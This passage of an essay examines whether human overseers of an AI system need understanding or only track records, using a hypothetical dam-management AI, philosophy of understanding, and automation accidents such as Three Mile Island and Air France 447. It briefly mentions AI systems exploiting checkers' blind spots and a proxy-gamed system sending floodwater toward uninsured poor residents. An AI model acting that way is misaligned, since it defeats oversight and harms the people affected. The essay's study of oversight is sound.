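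The older precedents, such as steam boilers, also involved no opponent. People attacking an AI system look for its weak points, and a system trained to win its checkers' approval can exploit their blind spots without anyone intending it. *Windows on Theory's Looking for car keys under the streetlight (2018)* suggests a closer parallel by comparing cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. German forces relied on the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War while the Allies were reading many of their messages. Enigma seemed to the Germans to have a good record because the people who broke it took care to hide their success.

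## What understanding is and what it adds to reliability

Some philosophers would say that Watt and Snow understood their work because they could answer "what if" questions about it, while others would require more. No one can say whether the river authority's hydrologists understand a morning's releases without knowing which standard applies to them.

### Accounts of understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out the main accounts. Stephen Grimm holds that people understand something when they grasp how its parts depend on one another. He pictures this as a map whose points are things that can vary and whose arrows show what affects what. For the dams, arrows might run from rainfall and soil wetness to runoff, and from runoff and releases to the river level in town. A hydrologist who understands the river can do more than recite the arrows; she can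 imagine a change in one value, such as wetter soil, and work out what else would change.

Alison Hills holds that understanding also requires an ability to reason, which she calls cognitive control. Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a vague sense of how the two claims are connected. Suppose the supplier tells a hydrologist that today's releases are high because the ground is saturated. Even if she correctly believes this, by Hills's standard she understands why the releases are high only if she can also work out, say, whether they should be high when the ground is frozen.

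For Henk de Regt, understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory of it. One sign of this ability is that scientists can see roughly what the theory implies without doing the calculation. He would expect a hydrologist to be able to tell from the forecast, without running the flood model, which dams should release water first. A technician who could only run the model would not be able to do this.

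Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin are more concerned with whole subjects than with single facts. For Kvanvig, a person must grasp how the pieces of a subject fit together, and the pieces must be true, but she may acquire them by luck. In his example, a reader's dyslexia happens to turn all the errors in a history book into truths, and she comes to understand the period. Elgin allows understanding to rest on useful simplifications, such as a flood model that treats a winding river as a straight channel. Both would expect the overseer to know the river basin as a whole, which is more than she needs to explain one release. The authority could hardly allow for luck as Kvanvig does, though, because it could not tell a lucky hydrologist from a mistaken one.

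If understanding is an ability, the supplier cannot pass it on by sending a sentence of explanation each morning. Grimm replies that this sometimes works. A person who hears that a friend is late because of traffic understands at once, since she already knows about traffic. By the same reasoning, one line might be enough for a trained hydrologist but not for the authority's accountant. (Whether an explanation written by an AI is true is a separate problem.)

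### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. Plato says people value knowledge more because it is tied down, like the statues of Daedalus, which would otherwise run away. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains, if the road at first seems to lead in the wrong direction, a traveller with only a true belief might lose confidence, while one who knows the way will probably carry on.

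The modern version is called the swamping problem. Greco and Pinto de Sa (2018), in *Epistemic value*, discuss it as a charge against reliabilism: if a belief is already true, a reliable source seems to add nothing to its value. Linda Zagzebski compared this to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

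1. Knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it.
2. Knowledge gets its value only from believing the truth.
3. Knowledge and true belief are equally successful in believing the truth.

Other recent answers reject the second or third claim. Dutant rejects the first, which he thinks confuses value with expected value. His answer suits the dam well. If this morning's releases are correct, the valley stays equally dry whether they came from a reliable source or a guess. But the hydrologists have to decide whether to accept the releases before they know whether they are correct, and a reliable source raises the expected value of accepting them.

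Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson added in 2009 that a reliable source is also likely to be right next time. Suppose a system that is right 98% of the time and a guesser who is right 60% of the time both get today's releases right. If errors are independent, the system has an 82% chance of getting the next ten decisions right, and the guesser has less than a 1% chance.

Understanding helps people judge a particular case, while a success rate treats every case in its class alike. Suppose the system empties a third of a reservoir during a dry week. A hydrologist who knows only the 98% figure has some reason to trust the release, but she cannot tell whether it is one of the 2%. If she knows that deep snow above the reservoir is about to melt, she can see why the release makes sense, and if there is no snow, she can object. This is close to Plato's idea that people tie down a true belief by working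 out the reason for it. Several scholars now think that *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding".

Some philosophers also value understanding for its own sake. Duncan Pritchard observes that someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides will still want to know how. This curiosity is a good reason for scientists to keep studying a result they already accept. But it gives the river authority no reason to delay a release, because the people downstream care about not being flooded.

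### Babylonian and Greek astronomy

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used ancient astronomy to show that people can predict events without being able to explain them. The Babylonians were excellent at prediction and knew, for example, that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. According to *Analyzing shell structure from Babylonian and modern times*, they built their lunar schemes from observations collected over hundreds of years, and there is no evidence that they had a geometrical model of the planets or any theory of how planets move. Science 2.0's *Prediction vs Understanding* quotes Toulmin and June Goodfield's judgement that the Babylonians forecast "in a way which did nothing to explain the events in question".

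Early Greek theorists tried to explain eclipses, but the Babylonians were better at predicting them. Anaximander thought an eclipse happened when a hole in a ring of fire became blocked. His explanation was false and gave no way to work out the date of the next eclipse.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, takes up Toulmin's contrast and credits the Greek habit of imagining mechanisms with a later success, Eratosthenes's measurement of the Earth. Eratosthenes knew that at noon on midsummer's day the Sun was directly overhead at Syene in Egypt but a fiftieth of a circle from overhead at Alexandria. He concluded that the Earth's circumference was fifty times the distance between the two cities. His calculation depended on picturing the Earth as round and the Sun as very far away, and he could not have got the figure from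 any list of past eclipses.

The Babylonians also kept lists that paired signs in the sky with events on Earth. *"Astronomy" or "astrology"* (2010) points out that they learned to predict the signs but not the events. They recorded both in the form "when *x*, then *y*", and nothing in their practice showed them that only some of these pairs had a cause behind them. A reliabilist could fairly reply that they only needed to count how often the events followed the signs.

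Toulmin's contrast also doesn't fit later Greek astronomy well, because Hipparchus and Ptolemy combined Babylonian records with geometrical theories. And a false theory can predict well. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think that AI in physics is moving back towards Babylonian-style prediction. But they also mention that Ptolemy described refraction quite accurately while being wrong about how vision works. An overseer with such a theory would predict well but wrongly believe that she understood her predictions.

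### Noticing errors nobody has seen before

Understanding may also have practical uses for an overseer. One argument is that it helps her notice novel errors:

1. A track record contains only the kinds of error that have already happened.
2. People who design checks from the record will look for those kinds.
3. Someone who grasps what a right answer depends on can notice that an output does not fit, even if nobody has seen such an error before.
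4. So an overseer who understands the subject can catch some errors that the record gives no warning of.

Suppose 40 millimetres of rain fall on 100 square kilometres of hills above a reservoir. If half of it runs off, two million cubic metres of water should arrive, but the gauge records only half a million. The system has learned that low inflow means dry weather, so it recommends keeping the reservoir full. A hydrologist knows that the other 1.5 million cubic metres must be somewhere. Although she has never seen it happen, she realises that a landslide may have blocked the stream and formed a lake. The lake could burst, so she wants space in the reservoir.

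The strongest objection is that experts also see problems that aren't there. Suppose the system makes a novel error in one decision in 1,000, and the hydrologist notices half of these but also objects to 2% of good releases. Over 10,000 decisions, she will catch five errors and raise about 200 false alarms. If she replaces the system's figures with her own whenever she objects, and hers are right 90% of the time, she will introduce about 20 errors while removing at most five. If she instead sends someone to look at the stream, a false alarm takes only a morning's work. So the argument better justifies a power to stop and investigate than a power to overrule. The authority could also program the water-balance check into a computer, though somebody would first have to understand why the water should balance.

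### Steering when goals or conditions change

Understanding may also help an overseer to change course:

1. A record shows how well a system pursued its old goal in the old conditions.
2. If either changes, the overseer needs to know what would happen if the authority acted differently.
3. Records of what has happened cannot settle this without assumptions about what causes what.
4. Someone who understands the subject can supply those assumptions.

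The third premise comes from Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of question. The first is about seeing (how likely is *y* when we observe *x*?), the second about doing (how likely is *y* if we make *x* happen?) and the third about imagining (what would have happened if we had acted differently?). Data on one level are not enough to answer questions on a higher one. For instance, a shop's sales figures do not show what would happen if it doubled its prices.

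Suppose a riverside meadow flooded on 100 of the 1,000 days in the dam record, and nobody minded. Now a farmer has planted an orchard there, and the authority wants to keep it dry.

| Weather and release | Days | Days on which the meadow flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, large release | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| Storm, small release | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| No storm, large release | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| No storm, small release | 780 | 0 (0%) |

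The meadow flooded on 46% of days with a large release (92 of 200) and on 1% of days with a small one (8 of 800). A manager might conclude that banning large releases would almost end the flooding. But storms cause both large releases and floods. The hydrologists can allow for this with a formula that Pearl gives for such cases, in which *z* is the weather and "do" marks an action rather than an observation:

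*P*(flood | do(small)) = Σ *P*(flood | small, *z*) × *P*(*z*) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 8%

So the ban would reduce flooding only from 10% of days to 8%. The table alone does not show that this formula applies. The hydrologists also have to know that storms affect releases and not the other way round, and that no other common cause matters much.

An AI may know this too. Language models now routinely answer questions about actions they have not encountered before, which Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine could do. The authority could tell its system about the orchard and keep deferring to it. Shalyt and colleagues consider that future AI systems may make discoveries in a mathematics they cannot explain to people, in which case insisting on human understanding might only slow progress. But the authority's system's record comes from pursuing the old goal, and nobody has measured how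 well it protects orchards. Until someone does, a hydrologist who can do the calculation above can independently check its advice.

### Foreseeing where a method will fail

The remaining argument is about limits:

1. Every method relies on conditions, and some of them never varied while people were collecting its record.
2. The record therefore cannot show what happens when those conditions change.
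3. Someone who knows why the method works can name some of them.
4. So she can foresee some failures before they happen.

The Babylonian eclipse cycle has a limit of this sort. Eclipses occur only when the Moon is full or new near one of the two points where its tilted path crosses the Sun's. After each cycle of 223 months, the Moon's position relative to the crossing point has shifted by about half a degree, so a series of eclipses 18 years apart ends after roughly 1,200 to 1,500 years. Someone who knew the geometry could work out when the series would end, but someone with only the list would see dozens of eclipses occur on time and get no warning that it was about to stop.

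The system may have learned that water from the top dam takes six hours to reach the town, using records in which the river's flow never exceeded 400 cubic metres per second. A hydrologist knows that above 500 the river spreads over the fields and slows down, so she can warn that the six-hour figure will be wrong in a big flood.

Theories, however, have gaps too, as the partners of Long-Term Capital Management discovered. Engineers can also look for a method's limits by testing it on extreme cases, as researchers did when they removed strong cyclones from an AI weather model's training data. But nobody can test every extreme case, and those researchers knew enough about storms to choose an informative one. Pearl similarly argues that when an environment changes, associations in the data are not enough to identify which mechanisms the change has affected. Understanding is therefore most useful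 here for deciding what to test.

### Whether people must see inside the system

The hydrologists in these examples needed to know about the river, not about the system's internal workings. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan goes further and argues that people can understand a subject through a model that remains opaque to them. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its subject.

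She begins with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, although the rule allows coins to stay in mixed neighbourhoods. This showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. The model began to explain segregation in real cities years later, when researchers found some evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

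Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- A network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it offers possible explanations that researchers still have to investigate.
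- A network that guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five photographs per person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

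The comparison is persuasive about the third network, whose high score explains nothing, but the skin cancer case is harder. The evidence connecting moles with cancer was just as strong for the network that relied on doctors' ink marks instead. So the overseer also needs evidence about which features her particular model uses. Sullivan partly accepts this. She recommends tests that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, and she later wrote that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on rather than its inner details.

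Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's account and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the principle behind it. Kepler's laws of planetary motion are an example. On that view, even a well-supported link might give the hydrologists an accurate description of the river without explaining it.

For the dam, Sullivan's approach would have engineers change the soil wetness in the system's inputs to see whether the releases changed, while hydrologists provided the evidence that soil wetness affects floods. Neither group would need to follow the system's calculations.

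### When people only feel that they understand

After three years with the system, the hydrologists may feel that they understand its releases. De Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and an experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) suggests that it can be misleading.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.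 People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies found the illusion in experts and children too.

Part of the drop may be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower on a second measurement. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes some overconfidence of this kind to it, though researchers disagree about how much. Regression to the mean would not easily explain why the drop was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. A hydrologist skilled at using the dam system could easily make that mistake.

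Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI will lead scientists to overestimate their own understanding more often. They cite experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it, and others in which students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may likewise believe she can explain it, even though the model may barely resemble the process that produced the data.

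They also describe two illusions that can affect a whole field. Scientists may mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing, and they may think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects the views of its makers and its training data. The river authority's staff could fall for both. They might stop asking about groundwater because the system predicts only river levels, or forget that the supplier decided how to weigh farmland against houses. Messeri and Crockett inferred these dangers from studies of other situations and did not measure them in scientists using AI.

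This evidence counts against taking an overseer's word that she understands, but not against understanding itself. It also suggests asking her for an explanation as an easy test. Heck (2026) adds in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists can expose their illusions through formal models and preregistration (recording a prediction before seeing the data).

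The hydrologists could do the same. Once a week, one of them could write down how the river would respond if the rain came six hours early or a gate stayed shut, then compare her answer with the flood model's output or, where possible, with what the river did. After a year the authority would have about 50 of her predictions checked. That is enough to distinguish someone who is right 90% of the time from someone who is guessing between two answers, but not from someone who is right 95% of the time.

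## What operators need to know when automation fails

Pilots and nuclear plant operators have supervised automatic systems for decades, so their experience is the most direct evidence on whether understanding helps people catch errors they have not seen before. The evidence comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and from accident investigations.

### The ironies of automation

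Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators of an automated plant have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, but if it works well for years, they don't get the practice they need for this.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. An operator who has only monitored an automated process for several years may have become a beginner again. When he takes over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual. He may also know too little about the plant's current state. Bainbridge says manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An automatic controller can also hide a fault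 by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough. The operator then has no sound basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to reject, so she called monitoring them "an impossible task".

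Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The river authority may be in the same position. Its older hydrologists set releases themselves before the AI system arrived, but anyone hired since has only approved the system's figures. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

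### An experiment with a Star Trek control panel

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument. In the same year, Kieras and Bovair (1983) reported two experiments on whether knowing how a device works helps people learn to operate it, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. They published the experiments as a journal article in 1984.

The device was a panel with switches, buttons and four lights, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people learned ten procedures by rote. Another twenty first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship in *Star Trek*. They studied a diagram showing power flowing from the ship to a booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and from either accumulator to the phasers. Both groups then had identical training. Eight of the ten procedures dealt with faults, such as a dead accumulator,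 and some included unnecessary steps to test whether anyone would find a shortcut.

| Measure | With the diagram | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

Learning how the device worked took 19 minutes on average and saved about 13 minutes of training, so it did not save time overall on the first day. Kieras and Bovair point out that almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network works. They expected this knowledge to help mainly when people have no suitable procedure or have forgotten it.

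The second experiment tested this. Ten people had to work out the procedures, including what to do about eight faults that nobody had shown them. On their first attempts, those with the diagram needed an average of 9.2 actions per fault, and those without it needed 23.1. All five people without the diagram said at some point that the device seemed unreliable or random, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. By their final attempts, both groups needed about eight actions. The group without the diagram had learned the same procedures by trial and error on a toy panel, but operators can't safely learn that way on a reactor.

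The diagram also led to some mistakes. In the first experiment, 28% of the errors by people who had studied it were cases of giving up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work, compared with 5% in the rote group. One fault called for an inference that hardly anyone made. If the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers do not fire, the phasers must be broken, so trying the other accumulator is pointless. A week after training, only two of the 18 people who had studied the diagram got this right, compared with four of the 19 who had not.

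Kieras concluded in a later report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that the general principles behind a device are not important to its users. They benefited from knowledge that let them infer the exact steps. A hydrologist who has to take over the dams would therefore gain more from knowing how the gates, reservoirs and gauges are connected than from a course in fluid mechanics. But every fault in these experiments was in a part that the diagram showed, so we cannot tell from them how people would cope with a fault in something it left out.

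### Does more automation make recovery harder?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work, so one that chooses a patient's treatment has a higher degree than one that only draws attention to unusual symptoms. Because the experiments used different measures, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the results with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

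| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The damage seemed greatest when a system went from supplying information to choosing actions, as the dam system does. In experiments that spanned this change, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them had measured this, and both came from the same Berlin research group. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

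Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve in the plant had failed while the system that automated the procedures kept working, and that this system may well have helped the crews deal with the valve. They added that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the predicted trade-off.

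This is a good objection, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from the simple ones in most experiments. So there is fair evidence that beginners recover badly when a machine that was doing most of their work fails, but little evidence either way about experts.

### Three Mile Island

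At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean the valve was closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

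Emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators then cut the flow to less than 100 because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and their training had taught them never to let the system fill up completely. They did not realize that water was boiling in the reactor and that the steam was pushing water into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the reactor lost water. Much of the reactor's core was eventually uncovered and severely damaged.

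*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that even the senior operators lacked the depth of understanding to deal with such a confusing situation. It also concluded that the core would have survived if they had left the emergency pumps alone. People who understood nothing and deferred to the automatic system would therefore have done better than these operators, who had learned a rule without learning its limits.

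Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of stuck valve in September 1977, with no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9% power. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors saw the danger and wrote a memo urging it to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The operators at Three Mile Island could have managed with one good instruction, but it took an engineer who understood the reactor to see that they needed it.

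### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the unreliable readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but this mode lacked that protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

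According to the French accident investigators, the BEA, whose times are given in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never referred to it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed had become too low for the computers to accept. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) quotes the chief investigator as saying that the two co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall.

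All the pilots had learned what a stall is. Their procedure for unreliable airspeed, setting a standard nose angle and engine power, would have worked even if they had not known about the ice. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) quotes the BEA as saying that the crew's failure to control the flight path made it impossible to understand the situation and find the planned solution. The BEA had studied more than a dozen earlier cases in which crews similarly lost their speed readings and kept control. This crew may have lacked practice in flying by hand at high altitude as much as they lacked knowledge, and the BEA recommended more training in both.

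### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, then repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

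Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It assumed that pilots would not need to know why the stabilizer was moving, because they already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which was to switch off its motor. Indonesia's investigators found that the fault did not look like the one in the procedure. Pilots expected a runaway stabilizer to keep moving, but MCAS stopped whenever they corrected it and started again five seconds later. Other alarms falsely warned of a stall and of conflicting speeds. The Lion Air captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely without having heard of MCAS.

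The Ethiopian crew did have information about MCAS, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched off the stabilizer motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but thought Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's failure to reduce speed. The pilots had more or less the right diagnosis and procedure, but they also needed to know that high speed could stop the procedure from working.

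### Procedures that need no diagnosis

Boeing had some reason to assume that crews can act safely without knowing the cause. Nuclear plants have worked this way since the 1980s. Before Three Mile Island, operators had to diagnose the accident and then follow the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. Afterwards, American regulators required procedures based on symptoms.

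In the version for reactors made by Westinghouse, the crew keeps checking six things:

- The nuclear chain reaction has stopped.
- Water is cooling the core.
- Something is carrying the heat away from the cooling system.
- The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
- The containment building is intact.
- The cooling system holds the right amount of water.

For each function, a short chart leads from instrument readings to a colour. If the colour is red, the crew must restore that function immediately, whatever caused the problem.

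At Three Mile Island, the operators needed to know how close the water was to boiling. At about 2,200 pounds per square inch, roughly the reactor's normal pressure, water boils at about 650°F. At 1,000 pounds it boils at about 545°F, so water at 560°F is liquid at the higher pressure but turns to steam at the lower one. The control room displayed both temperature and pressure, but the operators had nothing to help them interpret the two together. A rule to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point would have let them protect the core without finding out that a valve was open.

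These procedures are good evidence that operators do not always have to understand what is happening. But the engineers who wrote them had to understand the reactor well enough to work out in advance which functions mattered and which readings would indicate a problem.

The procedures fail if the readings are wrong. At Fukushima, the tsunami of March 2011 cut off nearly all power to the first reactor, and the operators lost most of their instruments. When they got a water gauge working that night, it showed water above the fuel, although the fuel was already uncovered. Anyone who followed a chart from that reading would have ended up at the wrong colour. The procedures also work less well for combinations of faults that their writers did not foresee. In 1994 Emilie Roth and colleagues reported on American crews in simulated emergencies that fitted the written procedures poorly. The crews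 still had to work out for themselves what was happening and judge whether the next step made sense. Bainbridge had already called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

The river authority could adopt similar rules. Whatever the AI recommends, staff would release more water when a reservoir came within a metre of the top of its dam, and less when the river in town reached a set level. These rules would be enough in most storms, but in the worst ones both would apply at once, and somebody would have to know whether the dam could survive another hour.

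### Recent evidence of lost skills

Two recent studies suggest that AI can weaken the skills people need to check it. One, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared only examinations that the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

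Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier in the second. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, less than they had found without it in the first. This suggests something besides lost skill had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

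In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer would most need to check an AI's code. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. People who mostly let the AI write the code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or about concepts tended to score 65% or more. But they chose how to use it, so the better scorers may just have been more curious. The experiment studied learning a new skill, not losing an old one, so it is more relevant to the authority's new hydrologists than to its experienced ones.

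### From operators to judges of superhuman answers

People who judge an AI's answers often have more time than a flight crew. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A mathematician can spend months on a proof, so she would avoid much of what went wrong on Air France 447.

In other ways, checking an AI's outputs is harder than supervising an automated process. Operators can restore a lost skill through practice because people can run the process by hand. Practice won't help a checker if no human could have produced the answer, and the task Bainbridge called impossible then becomes the normal one. Reactors and aircraft also have instruments that show trouble, however badly, and engineers know what a safe state looks like, but no alarm signals a flaw in a proof. Training can also make an AI's errors harder for its checkers to see, whereas a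 stuck valve doesn't become harder to spot because operators have overlooked it before.

The experiments with the *Star Trek* panel are somewhat encouraging, because even a very superficial account of the device helped people with unfamiliar faults. But Kieras and Bovair warned that a device might be so complex that learning how it works would not help. A more direct test would use questions on which an AI is clearly better than the people checking it. Researchers could plant errors of a kind absent from the AI's track record, teach the subject to half of the checkers, give the other half only the track record, and count how many errors each group caught and how many good answers it rejected.

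## Correct answers to the wrong question

A checker who caught every error in an AI's answers could still approve a harmful answer, because the request itself may be flawed. An output counts as correct if it meets the specification, which states in words, tests or formal language what the system was asked to do. A system's reliability therefore depends on the specification.

In his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too quickly or irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a machine that plans a war as if it were a game. If the rules for winning differ from what its owners want for their country, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

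Suppose the dam system follows its instructions in 99.9% of decisions, but the instructions match what the valley needs in only 95% of them. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 94.9% of the decisions will be good. Reducing the system's failures to follow instructions to a tenth would raise that to 94.99%, while instructions that matched the valley's needs 99% of the time would raise it to 98.9%. If the authority judged each decision only against the instructions, it would record a 99.9% success rate both before and after the instructions improved.

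### Four faulty requests

A request can go wrong in at least four ways:

- It omits something that matters. The authority asks the system to prevent floods and keep the reservoirs as full as possible. In a dry week the system closes every gate, and the fish below the dams die.
- A measurable stand-in replaces the goal. The authority wants to reduce flood damage but scores the system on insurance claims, because it has those figures. The system learns to send floodwater to the part of the valley where few people can afford insurance.
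- A formal statement does not mean what its author intended. An engineer writes a safety rule in a language that a computer can check, but a convention of the language makes every possible plan satisfy the rule.
- The request rests on a mistake. Residents complain of water in their cellars, so the authority asks for a lower river. The water is coming from a broken main, so the river falls and the cellars stay wet.

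These failures can overlap, but people discover them in different ways. Any hydrologist would object to a plan to close every gate. To find the problem with insurance claims, somebody would have to compare them with the actual damage. Finding the third failure requires a reader who knows the formal language. Finding the fourth requires somebody to ask why the cellars are wet, and comparing the releases with the request would not prompt that question.

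### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Formal mathematics shows most clearly what a computer can check and what people still have to do. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, ζ. For a number *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

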